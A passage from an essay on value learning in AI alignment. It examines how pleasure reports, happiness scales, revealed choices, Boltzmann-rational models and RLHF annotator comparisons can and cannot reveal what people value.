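Premise 5 is harder to defend than premise 4. Nearly everyone agrees that pleasure feels good, but it is less clear that "good" in "feels good" means morally good. Sinhababu replies that goodness and pleasure may be the same property, as water and H2O are the same substance. But he grants that when two things are identical in this way, someone can know that one is present without being in a position to know that the other is. For example, people could recognize water long before they could know that it was H2O.

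To close this gap, Sinhababu analyses a good state of affairs as one that hope and delight represent accurately. He then suggests that these feelings represent whatever shares their pleasant character, much as feeling sad for a sad friend represents the friend's sadness. He leaves the full defence for another time. The suggestion may be correct, but anyone who must accept it before she can treat her pleasure as evidence of moral value is relying on a theory as well as introspection.

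*Against meta-ethical hedonism* discusses a similar comparison between the goodness of pleasure and the redness of a red experience, which supposedly can't be different from how it seems. Carlsmith argues that this doesn't help if the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasure itself, because someone can be directly acquainted with the pleasure without being acquainted with its value. The student can likewise be acquainted with her distress without knowing how much it matters.

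Sinhababu's conclusion is also about what is good, whereas the aim of value learning is to find out what people value. The student could agree that her distress was bad in itself and still want the blunt reply, because she cares more about passing. A developer who wanted to give her only pleasure would need to explain why pleasure should override what she wants.

Value learning could avoid relying on introspection by looking for the values that the brain uses. Patrick Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* considers one such target, the human reward function, which it describes as a person's innate disposition to treat some stimuli as good or bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some social interactions count as positive, and injury and illness as negative. People learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends because of how these relate to the innate rewards. The reward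 function is therefore more fundamental than a person's other values, which depend on her circumstances.

Butlin tests this target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. He compares such a life with a list of things philosophers often consider good, including friendship, knowledge and achievement. The results are partly encouraging. If people get high social reward only from real relationships, a high-reward life would include them. Some researchers also think that making progress in learning is itself rewarding.

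But Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism. First, the standard theory of reinforcement learning treats reward as a signal from outside the agent. The brain generates its own reward signals, so the "agent" might be only part of the person, and a life of electrical brain stimulation could then count as high in reward. Second, it is unclear how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same, a life of pleasant simulated experiences would score very highly, although many philosophers think such a life wouldn't be good. Third, people seem to use several systems for learning values, which may have different reward functions, and the theory may not fit human psychology at all.

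Butlin's test is sensible, but it uses prior judgements about friendship and simulated lives to decide whether the reward function is a good target. Where the two conflict, it favours the judgements, so it doesn't treat the reward function as ground truth.

### From a feeling to a number

Suppose a developer asks the student how much the blunt reply hurt, and she types 7 out of 10. Treating her answer as evidence of value requires a separate assumption at each of four steps: she has the feeling, she notices it, she puts it into words or a number, and someone concludes that it matters.

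The student may have felt hurt while reading, ashamed an hour later, and relieved the next morning when she knew what to revise. A developer who asks only how she felt while reading assumes that this is the feeling to measure.

The developer also assumes that attention reveals the feeling without changing it. Read and Loewenstein (1999) describe experiments in which people put their fingers in ice-cold water. Those who attended to the sensation typically judged it less unpleasant than those who tried to distract themselves. So asking people to monitor their pain may change the pain, or at least their judgement of it.

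When the student puts her experience into words or a number, the developer has to assume that she is sincere, that she understood the question, and that she uses the scale in a known way. The developer might try to check sincerity by training a model on examples that people have labelled as lies. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* points out that these labels are also human answers, which may have biases of their own.

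Even a perfect measurement of pain doesn't determine how much weight the pain should have. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, defend measuring pleasure and pain and using the results to evaluate outcomes, but only where "a separate value judgment" has made pleasure and pain a relevant criterion. They claim only that this is true of some outcomes. Painful medical procedures are a plausible example, while a reply that hurts someone but helps them pass an exam is a less clear one.

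### Two reports of the same pain

Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain, whereas modern economists usually mean the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin call the first *experienced utility* and the second *decision utility*. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so their decision utility is the same even though their experienced utility is very different.

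People can report experienced utility in two ways. *Instant utility* is how good or bad a moment feels, which people can report as it happens. *Remembered utility* is their later judgement of the whole episode. If the two always agreed, a developer could use whichever was easier to collect.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) set up a case in which people's reports during an experience disagree with their later choices. Thirty-two male students each completed two trials, in an order that varied between students. In the short trial, a student held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. He used a dial to rate his discomfort from moment to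 moment on a scale from 0 to 14. Later he had to choose one of the trials to repeat.

The long trial was the short trial plus another half minute of discomfort, yet 22 of the 32 students chose to repeat the long one. In a second version of the experiment, people didn't use the dial to report their pain as it happened, and 24 of 37 still chose the long trial, so the reporting doesn't explain the result.

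The students seem to have judged each trial mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignored how long it lasted. At 60 seconds, average discomfort was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, where it then fell by 2.65 to about 5.7. If discomfort was roughly at its worst at 60 seconds, the average of the worst and final readings is about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. The long trial is therefore better by this average, even though its total discomfort was greater. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points at the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly, as this explanation predicts.

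Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe a similar result from a study of 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination was over. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what had come before, and the patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less bad than the other patients did.

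Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake, and their case is strong. On average, the students rated the long trial as causing less discomfort overall, which can't be right if discomfort adds up over time. None of them mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to keep their hand in the water.

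Moment-by-moment reports may not always be the ground truth against which memory should be corrected. A runner might feel miserable for most of a four-hour marathon and later call it the best day of her year. Adding up her feelings from moment to moment would make the day a disaster, but few people would tell her she was mistaken on that basis. Her later judgement takes into account what the pain was for, which no report from the middle of the race could include. The pain from the cold water had no such purpose, so it seems reasonable to add it up.

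Measuring pain more accurately wouldn't settle which report to use, because one can accurately describe how the episode felt and the other how the person now regards it. Other facts can help, but only together with a judgement about what matters. If a student changed his mind when reminded that the long trial had lasted longer, that would be a reason to distrust his first choice, provided that better-informed judgements deserve more trust. If a milder memory made patients more likely to return for a test that could save their lives, doctors would have a reason to prolong the procedure, provided that living longer was worth a minute of discomfort. *Preferring more pain to less* (Perrett, 1999) asks whether doctors should add a period of milder pain for the sake of the memory, and argues on ethical grounds, not from measurement, that the experiments don't create a serious dilemma.

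### The spacing of a happiness scale

Comparing groups raises another problem, even if everyone reports honestly. Surveys often ask people whether they are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy", and researchers turn the answers into numbers and average them. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that such data usually can't show which of two groups is happier on average, because the answers give only the order of the categories, not how far apart they are.

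In the following invented example, ten people in each of two towns answer the question. The averages depend on whether the three answers count as 1, 2 and 3 or as 1, 2 and 5.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with 1, 2, 3 | Average with 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Town B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Town A is happier if the categories are evenly spaced, but Town B is happier if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is three times as large as the step below it. If "very happy" counts as 4, the towns tie at 2.2. People's answers are the same in all three cases, and they don't show which spacing is right.

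The order can change because Town B has more people at both ends. If one town had a larger share of people at or above every level, changing the spacing couldn't reverse the result. But Bond and Lang point out that people who give the same answer may not be equally happy, so even then the averages could reverse. They were able to reverse standard results in all nine prominent areas of happiness research they examined, using transformations of the scale that they considered plausible.

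Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, reply with evidence about what people do after giving these answers. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in three countries over four decades. People who gave lower numbers were more likely to later leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and to go to hospital. A single number predicted these events better than a combined set of economic and social variables did. Each step down the scale went with a roughly equal rise in the chance of leaving.

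This is good evidence that the numbers aren't arbitrary, and it makes very uneven spacing less plausible. But it supports even spacing only if the chance of leaving rises in a straight line as happiness falls. If very unhappy people are disproportionately likely to leave, the scale could be uneven in a way that cancels this out, and the graph would still be straight. Kaiser and Oswald's comparison of reported happiness with leaving therefore depends on an assumption about how the two are related.

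*Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer 2023) uses response times to learn about differences in happiness between people who give the same survey answer. Someone close to the border between "pretty happy" and "very happy" should take longer to decide than someone far above it. Liu and Netzer found that some standard assumptions about how happiness is distributed don't fit the response times, but that the overall evidence is consistent with the qualitative conclusions of the usual models. Their method assumes that slow answers come from being near a border. This assumption is easier to test than one about the spacing of happiness itself, because researchers can check whether people also slow down near borders when the right answer is known.

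Happiness surveys can still be useful despite Bond and Lang's argument. A large difference that holds under every reasonable spacing is worth taking seriously. But a developer who averages users' ratings and picks the system with the higher mean has chosen a spacing, and if the means are close, that choice may decide the result.

### Comparing one person's units with another's

Even a perfectly spaced scale for each person wouldn't show how one person's units compare with another's. Suppose two flatmates, Alice and Bob, both want the quiet bedroom. Alice says it would raise her happiness by 4 points, and Bob says it would raise his by 3. If their points are the same size, giving the room to Alice produces more happiness. But if each of Bob's points is worth 1.5 of Alice's, his 3 are worth 4.5 of hers, and giving it to Bob produces more. Bob's own choices don't reveal how large his points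 are, because multiplying all his values by the same positive number changes neither the order of his preferences nor the relative sizes of his gains and losses.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin think people do share a common scale, at least roughly. They argue that feeling "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" is a distinctive experience, like feeling that water is neither hot nor cold, and that it gives everyone the same zero point. They also cite data on 53 colonoscopy patients who gave no ratings during the procedure. An observer estimated each patient's discomfort every minute, and the average of the worst and final estimates correlated 0.71 with the patients' own later judgements. This correlation would be surprising if everyone used the scale in a completely private way.

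However, a shared zero doesn't fix the size of a unit. If one patient felt everything twice as intensely as another but winced and spoke in the same way, neither observation nor the ratings would reveal the difference. Human bodies are so alike that it is very reasonable to assume similar behaviour comes from similar feelings, but the ratings can't show whether that assumption is true. It also justifies more confidence about large differences, such as a burn against a pinprick, than about small ones, such as Alice's 4 against Bob's 3.

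Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), suggest that people settle such comparisons by convention. Each flatmate can estimate a *trade-off constant*. For Alice, this is the difference between her best and worst outcomes divided by her estimate of the same difference for Bob. She might think she has twice as much at stake as Bob, while he thinks they have equal amounts at stake. If they adjust their estimates until they agree, they have a common scale and can decide who gets the room. But they haven't discovered an existing fact, because they could have settled on a different number.

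A developer who serves millions of people can't wait for them all to agree, so it needs a rule for combining their ratings. One simple rule rescales each person's ratings so that their worst outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1. This gives someone who feels everything intensely the same range as someone who is hardly moved by anything. That may be fair, but fairness would be the reason to choose the rule, since the ratings don't show that the two people's feelings have the same range.

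## Choices as evidence of value

Economists in the 1930s also doubted that anyone could measure how much satisfaction people get from things. Paul Samuelson proposed studying only what people choose, an approach economists call *revealed preference*. If a shopper buys pears when she could have bought plums for the same money, an economist can record her choice without knowing how pears make her feel.

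Samuelson's 1938 paper aimed at "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis", as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Its central rule, the *weak axiom*, is a test of consistency. If someone chooses pears when plums are available, she shouldn't choose plums on another occasion when pears are available. Later work in this programme returned to utility functions. In 1950 Houthakker showed that people who pass a stricter version of the test buy as if they were maximising some utility function. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices.

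A utility function calculated in this way summarises the shopper's past choices, and economists use it to predict her next ones. It needn't describe anything in her mind. If it also captured what she values, a developer could learn her values without trusting what she said about her feelings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds roughly this assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, in RLHF, and in recommender systems that show people whatever they are most likely to click on.

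Choices can mislead as evidence of value because people choose between things as they believe them to be. Beck discusses the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would probably be wrong about what she would choose to eat next.

### The last apple

A deeper problem arises even when nobody is mistaken about anything. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent by looking only at the choices.

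In Sen's example, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. These choices violate the weak axiom, because she picks nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. But she isn't being inconsistent, since she likes apples and doesn't like taking the last one.

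Her choices pass the test if the options are "take the last apple", "take an apple and leave one for somebody else" and "take nothing", but fail if the options are just "apple" and "nothing". Whether she is consistent therefore depends on how she understands her options, and a record of who took which fruit doesn't contain that information.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) repairs the theory by adding the norm to it. For each set of options, the economist lists the ones that good manners forbid. The theory then requires only that the guest's choice be at least as good as the other permitted options. This handles the apple well, but the mathematics allows almost any list, including one that forbids everything the guest didn't choose on each occasion. With that list, any choices would fit any ranking of the options. Bossert and Suzumura don't recommend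 arbitrary lists, but justifying a sensible one requires knowing something about manners.

Describing every option in full detail doesn't avoid such judgements, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains. A person who takes an apple over a banana may prefer apples, or whatever is on the left, or apples on Monday afternoons in Paris. If the descriptions include everything she could possibly care about, no option ever appears in two different choices. Her choices then can't be inconsistent, but they also can't show anything about what she would do next time. To learn from her choices, an economist has to treat some situations as the same, which means assuming the differences between them don't matter to her.

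### A defence of revealed preference

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020) argues in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that revealed preference can survive these criticisms, and that economists need to accept only "a limited mentalism". They have to describe options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs, and include any feature she perceives that would change her choice. But they can still treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern of choice between options described this way. On this account, Sam chose what she believed was avocado cream, and the guest declined an apple that she saw was the last one.

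In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma's (2021) main reason for not treating preferences as mental states is that people choose in many different ways. Some choices come from habit, others from impulse, a sense of obligation or careful calculation. Economists have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A theory that doesn't specify what causes choices can cover all of these cases, provided the choices are consistent.

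The concession about beliefs may also require assumptions about desires. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) discusses two men who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but wrongly believes that it is closed. On Thoma's account the two men make different choices, though anyone watching would see them do the same thing. An economist needs to know what Tony believes to describe his choice correctly. Hausman argues that nobody can work out beliefs from behaviour without assuming something about desires. Even taking Tony's word that he thinks Vesuvio is closed assumes that he wants to tell the truth.

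Beck objects to the other half of the concession, because a feature such as being the last apple changes the guest's choice only if she cares about it, so an economist who decides which features to include is already using information about her motives. This seems only partly right. An economist could add and remove apples and see what she does, without any view about why. But there are too many features to test, so the economist has to guess which ones are worth testing. Beck uses an example of Thoma's in which someone drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before an important meeting. An economist who had watched her only on ordinary days could fit all her choices perfectly with a function that always ranks coffee higher, but that function would wrongly predict coffee on the day of the meeting.

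Thoma may well be right about economics, where the main purpose is often to predict what people will buy. But value learning often requires asking whether a choice was a mistake. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, then the student who picked the gentle reply preferred it, and there is no further question of whether she made a mistake.

### Planners and reward functions

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how little a person's behaviour reveals about her values if she can make mistakes. The paper divides a person into a reward function and a *planner*, whatever turns her wants into behaviour, including her reasoning, biases and bad habits. A developer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

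Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the developer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits the person's behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever reward function it is given.

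Take a weak chess player who loses most of his games. The following four explanations all predict every move he makes.

| What he wants | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| To win | He tries to win but plays badly | Better moves |
| To make exactly the moves he makes | Fully rational | Leaving him alone |
| To avoid exactly the moves he makes | Fully anti-rational: he always does what he wants least | Any other moves |
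| Nothing | Indifferent: he moves as he does whatever he wants | Nothing in particular |

The first explanation is obviously the sensible one, but his moves don't favour it over the others. Watching more games can't help, since all four explanations predict the same moves in every game he could play. This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell found, much of which a developer could remove by watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments.

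A cautious compromise doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible behaviour by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Since the person's behaviour rules out no reward function, the developer can't rule out that one.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

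When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. For example, "the sun rises every day" and "the sun rises every day until next Tuesday" both fit every sunrise so far. The second theory needs an extra clause, which is a reason to reject it. It would be natural to reject the anti-rational account of the chess player for the same reason.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument that simplicity fails goes roughly as follows:

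1. An explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and applying one to the other gives the person's behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. Given a program for the behaviour, a few more lines turn it into any of the three absurd explanations. For example, the fully rational one needs only a rule that gives 1 point to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the most points.
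3. So the absurd explanations are all within a few lines of the shortest explanation possible.

Even a very short sensible explanation can therefore be at most a few lines shorter than the absurd ones. Suppose the shortest program that produces the chess player's moves tries to win but looks only one move ahead. An absurd explanation could use the same program to produce his moves and add a few lines stating that he wants to make exactly those moves, so it would be almost as short.

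A more troubling rival explanation reverses the sign of every reward in the sensible one and has the planner reverse the signs back before acting. Under this explanation the player wants to lose, but the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible explanation of a whole human is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this bias is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They call their claim about length a conjecture, and their evidence for it is mostly qualitative. But their main result doesn't depend on it, because simplicity can't single out the sensible explanation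 even if the absurd ones are only equally short.

The result depends on the programming language. Someone could make the sensible explanation the simplest by inventing a language in which a single symbol stands for it, but they would first have to know which explanation was sensible.

The result matters because the same choices can also fit different values in cases where, unlike in chess, it isn't obvious what the person wants. A student who puts off revising until the last night may be lazy by her own standards, or she may enjoy her free evenings more than she would a better mark. Both explanations fit what she does, but they lead to opposite advice.

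### A choice made 80 per cent of the time

Most systems that learn from choices avoid the absurd explanations by assuming a planner in advance. The usual one is the *Boltzmann* rule, also called the logistic rule when there are two options. It assumes that people tend to choose the better option, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. The probability of choosing A over B is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

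Here *d* is how much better A is than B for the person, and *b* is how strongly her choices depend on that difference. If *b* is 0, she chooses at random, and if *b* is very large, she almost always picks the better option.

Suppose someone choosing between A and B picks A 80 per cent of the time, or four times as often as B. Under the rule, this ratio equals exp(b × d), so b × d must be ln 4, or about 1.39. Her choices determine only this product.

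| b | d | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | A is better for her |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | A is better by twice as much, and she chooses less reliably |
| −1 | −1.39 | B is better, and she tends to pick the worse option |

If she faced the same choice a million times, the developer could estimate the 80 per cent figure more precisely. But all three rows predict 80 per cent, so the extra data wouldn't favour any of them.

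The difference between the first two rows is often harmless, because doubling every gap leaves her ranking unchanged and a machine that served only her would make the same decisions. The difference matters if the developer wants to weigh her gains against someone else's, as with the flatmates who both wanted the quiet bedroom. The third row reverses her ranking, and the developer excludes it by assuming that *b* is positive.

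That assumption is usually safe, but in the cold-water experiment, 22 of 32 students chose the trial with more pain. A developer who treated the group as one person with *b* = 1 would conclude that the more painful trial was better by ln(22/10), or about 0.79. If the choice was a mistake, as the researchers thought, *b* was in effect negative.

The value of *b* may also change from one choice to the next. Suppose the same person picks C over D 90 per cent of the time, so b × d is ln 9, or about 2.20. If *b* is 1 for both choices, C beats D by more than A beats B. But if she pays more attention to the second choice, and *b* is 2 for that one, C beats D by only 1.10, less than the 1.39 by which A beats B. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods use a single fixed value, and proposes varying it so that comparisons more affected by bias count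 for less. This could improve the results, but somebody has to decide which comparisons are biased.

Under this rule, mistakes help show how much better one option is than another. Someone who always picked the better option would pick A every time whether it was slightly or enormously better, so her choices would show only the order of her preferences. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) proves something similar about an adviser trying to learn what the players of a game want. If the players choose noisily according to the Boltzmann rule, the adviser can learn a good deal about the sizes of their gains, but this becomes impossible as they approach perfect rationality. The mistakes are informative only if they follow the assumed rule. If the person in the example slips one time in five regardless of what is at stake, her choosing A 80 per cent of the time shows that A is better,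 but not by how much.

People also make systematic mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several, such as weighing losses more heavily than gains and answering the same question differently when it is reworded. More data averages out random errors but makes a system more confident in systematic ones.

### Treating every kind of feedback as a choice

A robot can learn from more than explicit choices. Its owner might push it away, tell it to stay off the rug, or switch it off in a panic. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how to treat all of these as choices under the Boltzmann rule. The method has three steps:

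1. List the options the person was choosing from, even if nobody presented them as options.
2. Translate each option into something the robot could do. Jeon and colleagues call this translation the *grounding function*.
3. Assume that the person is more likely to pick options whose translations have higher reward, and use the choice to update the robot's beliefs about the reward function.

When someone switches a robot off, they could have done nothing instead. Switching it off makes the robot stay still from then on, while doing nothing lets it carry on with its plan. The robot concludes that staying still was probably better than carrying on. It can also learn from the state of a room. If the shoes by the door are neatly lined up, someone probably took the trouble to arrange them, which suggests that they like tidy shoes.

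This is a useful way to combine different kinds of signal, and its interpretive assumptions are easy to find because there is one in each step. The first step assumes the robot knows what the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that this is risky when the options are implicit, because the robot may get them wrong. If a guest eats crisps because she hasn't noticed the cake, a robot that includes the cake among her options will conclude she prefers crisps to cake.

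The second step assumes that the robot knows what the options meant to the person. Suppose an owner switches off a robot vacuum cleaner because the phone has rung. The robot may conclude that it was doing something wrong to the carpet. It would do better to translate the option the owner rejected as "carry on making noise during a phone call", but to do that it has to know that the call matters. Similarly, a robot that sees the options of Sen's dinner guest as "apple" and "nothing" will conclude that she doesn't like apples, and might stop buying them.

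The third step assumes that people's choices roughly serve their wants. Jeon and colleagues argue mathematically for the Boltzmann rule because it adds the fewest further assumptions about someone whose choices fall short of the best by a given amount on average. This is a good reason to use the rule for someone who does nearly as well as possible by her own standards, but it isn't a reason to think that people do.

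### What recent results add

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 calculate how much a developer can learn from choices under different assumptions. Under strong assumptions, the developer can learn a great deal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if someone follows the Boltzmann rule while planning ahead, and the developer knows what her actions lead to and how much she discounts the future, her behaviour determines her reward function except for adjustments like a bonus for arriving at a junction that cancels out on leaving it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that her behaviour can't reveal these adjustments because her choices depend only on how the options in each situation compare with each other.

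Rawat and Rust give a formula for the size of the remaining gap. If a driver passes 10 junctions with 3 exits each, there are 30 unknown rewards, one for each exit. But the shares of trips that take each exit add up to 100 per cent at every junction, so the data supply only 2 independent numbers per junction, or 20 in all. The developer has to fix the other 10 by assumption.

Needing 10 numbers is far better than having every possible reward function fit the data, but the improvement comes from assuming that the driver follows the Boltzmann rule. If she doesn't, the method still produces a definite reward function, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, but it may not be hers. So a definite result isn't evidence that the assumption was correct.

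Weaker assumptions about how people choose are more likely to be true, but a developer can learn less from choices by relying on them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out what works for them. It first assumes only that they are *no-regret* learners, which roughly means that over time they do about as well on average as if they had followed the best fixed strategy from the start. Under this assumption, a developer can generally learn only their favourite action in each situation. If someone tries a few breakfasts and settles on omelettes, the developer can learn that she likes omelettes best, but not whether she prefers porridge to toast. Under the Boltzmann rule, the developer can estimate the other rewards too, but the paper notes that a learner who followed the rule perfectly would already have to know exactly how good each option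 was.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion about comparisons, the signal that RLHF often uses. In its model, a choice can depend on how much better one option is, how much attention the person pays to that difference, and a *default*, which is a pull towards one option for some other reason, such as a habit of picking whichever reply comes first. In the 80 per cent case, attention times the value gap, plus the default, must equal 1.39. If B is better by 1 and her attention is 1, a default of 2.39 towards A explains her choices perfectly.

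The paper proves that any rewards can fit any comparison data, given the right set of defaults. If the developer assumes there are no defaults, the data show which option in each pair is better, but not by how much, because attention may vary between pairs. A larger model or more comparisons of the same kind can't separate the effects of rewards, defaults and attention. A prior, meaning an assumption about which rewards are likely before seeing the data, can favour one answer, but that answer then comes from the prior rather than the comparisons.

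People's behaviour also doesn't fully reveal what they believe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's actions determine its model of the world, and treats that model as only partly identifiable. So a developer who uses Thoma's limited mentalism to describe people's options can't expect to infer the beliefs it requires from behaviour alone.

### Where the missing assumption could come from

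People understand each other quite well, which is the strongest reason to doubt that any of this matters. If someone pushes repeatedly at a door marked "pull", everyone who sees it concludes that she wants to get through and has misread the sign, not that she enjoys pushing doors. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements all the time and often agree about them. But their theorem applies to human observers too, so they argue that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make.

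This reply seems right. The onlookers do know what she wants, partly because they bring assumptions to what they see. So everyday understanding supplies the interpretive assumption and doesn't remove the need for it. Everyday understanding is also a good reason to trust that assumption when it comes to doors, but a weaker reason in cases where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite several such cases. In one study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

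A second reply is that a few weak assumptions may be enough when combined with enough data, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope. Suppose the person in the 80 per cent example also chooses repeatedly between two identical tickets, one of which costs £1 more, and picks the cheaper one 88 per cent of the time. If saving £1 is worth 1 unit to her, then *b* is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If *b* is the same when she chooses between A and B, then A is worth 1.39/2 units more to her than B, or about 70p.

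Two modest assumptions let us calculate a price from a product that was meaningless by itself. The first, that she would rather keep her money when the tickets are identical, is hard to deny. The second, that she chooses equally reliably in both cases, is less certain, since people may find prices easier to compare than, say, two kinds of advice. If *b* were only 1 for the second choice, A would be worth about £1.39 more. Weak assumptions can therefore be enough for some purposes, and a developer can check how much the answer changes when they are slightly wrong. But they are still assumptions about how choices relate to value, and the size of the answer here depends directly on the second one.

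The newest reply is that language models already contain the assumptions people share. A model trained on a large amount of human writing will normally attribute the chess player's defeats to bad play by someone who wanted to win, and no programmer has to define "mistake" for it. This is a practical advance because, if Armstrong and Mindermann are right about how complicated a sensible account of human mistakes is, nobody could write one by hand.

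But their result is about inferring wants from behaviour alone, so a model of this kind isn't a counterexample. Its training text records what people did, along with countless explanations of why they did it, by writers who took for granted that losing players usually want to win. The model gets its interpretive assumptions from those writers. Where nearly all of them agree, it probably interprets people about as well as a sensible stranger would. They would disagree about the student who chose the gentle reply. Some would say that she needed comfort that evening, and others that she was avoiding the truth. A developer can ask the model which explanation is more likely, but relying on its answer means trusting the mixture of opinions in its training text, or whatever later training has done to it.

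## Annotators' ratings and comparisons as evidence of value

Much of that later training relies on *annotators*, people whom developers pay to rate a model's replies or to say which of two is better. Their answers look more promising than a pulse reading or a purchase, because an annotator who calls a reply helpful has already judged it, and the developer doesn't have to infer a judgement from her behaviour. But to make that judgement she has to apply the concept "helpful", which people apply in different ways, so the label already involves some interpretation before the developer sees it.

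### A conversation about dates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected one widely used set of comparisons. Workers saw two replies and picked the "more helpful and honest" one. Their instructions included the words "lying isn't helpful".

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-examined some of these comparisons. In one, a user collecting ideas for dates likes the idea of board games and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" One reply stays with board games and offers to create a custom game for the couple. The other suggests dancing, hiking or cooking together. The original annotator chose the first reply. Yeh and colleagues count this as a clear mistake because the second reply understood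 the question, but they reword the question in their explanation to ask about "other activities". The user wrote only "others", which could mean other board games. The annotator's choice is at least defensible on that reading, although the chosen reply doesn't name any games.

The label also depends on the instructions. Annotators were asked to consider honesty as well as helpfulness, so one might mark down the first reply for claiming "I'm an expert on board games!" The answer options affect the label too, because workers had to pick a winner even if they thought both replies were poor. And one annotator may think that helping means giving a list of ideas, while another prefers an offer to work something out together. The reward model is trained only on the result that the first reply beat the second, without any of this information.

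Such differences are common. Yeh and colleagues examined comparisons on which their own annotators disagreed. They traced 29 per cent of the disagreement to different criteria, 37 per cent to different thresholds for the same criterion, and 28 per cent to subjective questions.

The wording of a question can also change what the answer is about. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that "Which best fits company policy?" prompts annotators to apply the developer's standards, whereas asking whether most people would find a reply offensive prompts them to give evidence about other people. Asking whether a system should be able to produce the reply gives annotators some authority to decide. An annotator could consistently think that most people would find a joke offensive and that a chatbot should still be able to tell it. If her answer about the chatbot is an exercise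 of authority, it may not be evidence of anything, just as a council's vote can decide what the council does without being evidence that the decision is right.

### The measurement model behind RLHF

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, set out what developers assume when they train a reward model on annotators' answers:

1. Each annotator has a preference about the replies.
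2. The task captures that preference.
3. When annotators disagree, combining their answers recovers the true signal.

Other researchers had already criticised the third assumption, so the paper focuses on the first two. According to the paper, these are reasonable when one reply is clearly better, but doubtful for questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, which an annotator may never have considered before.

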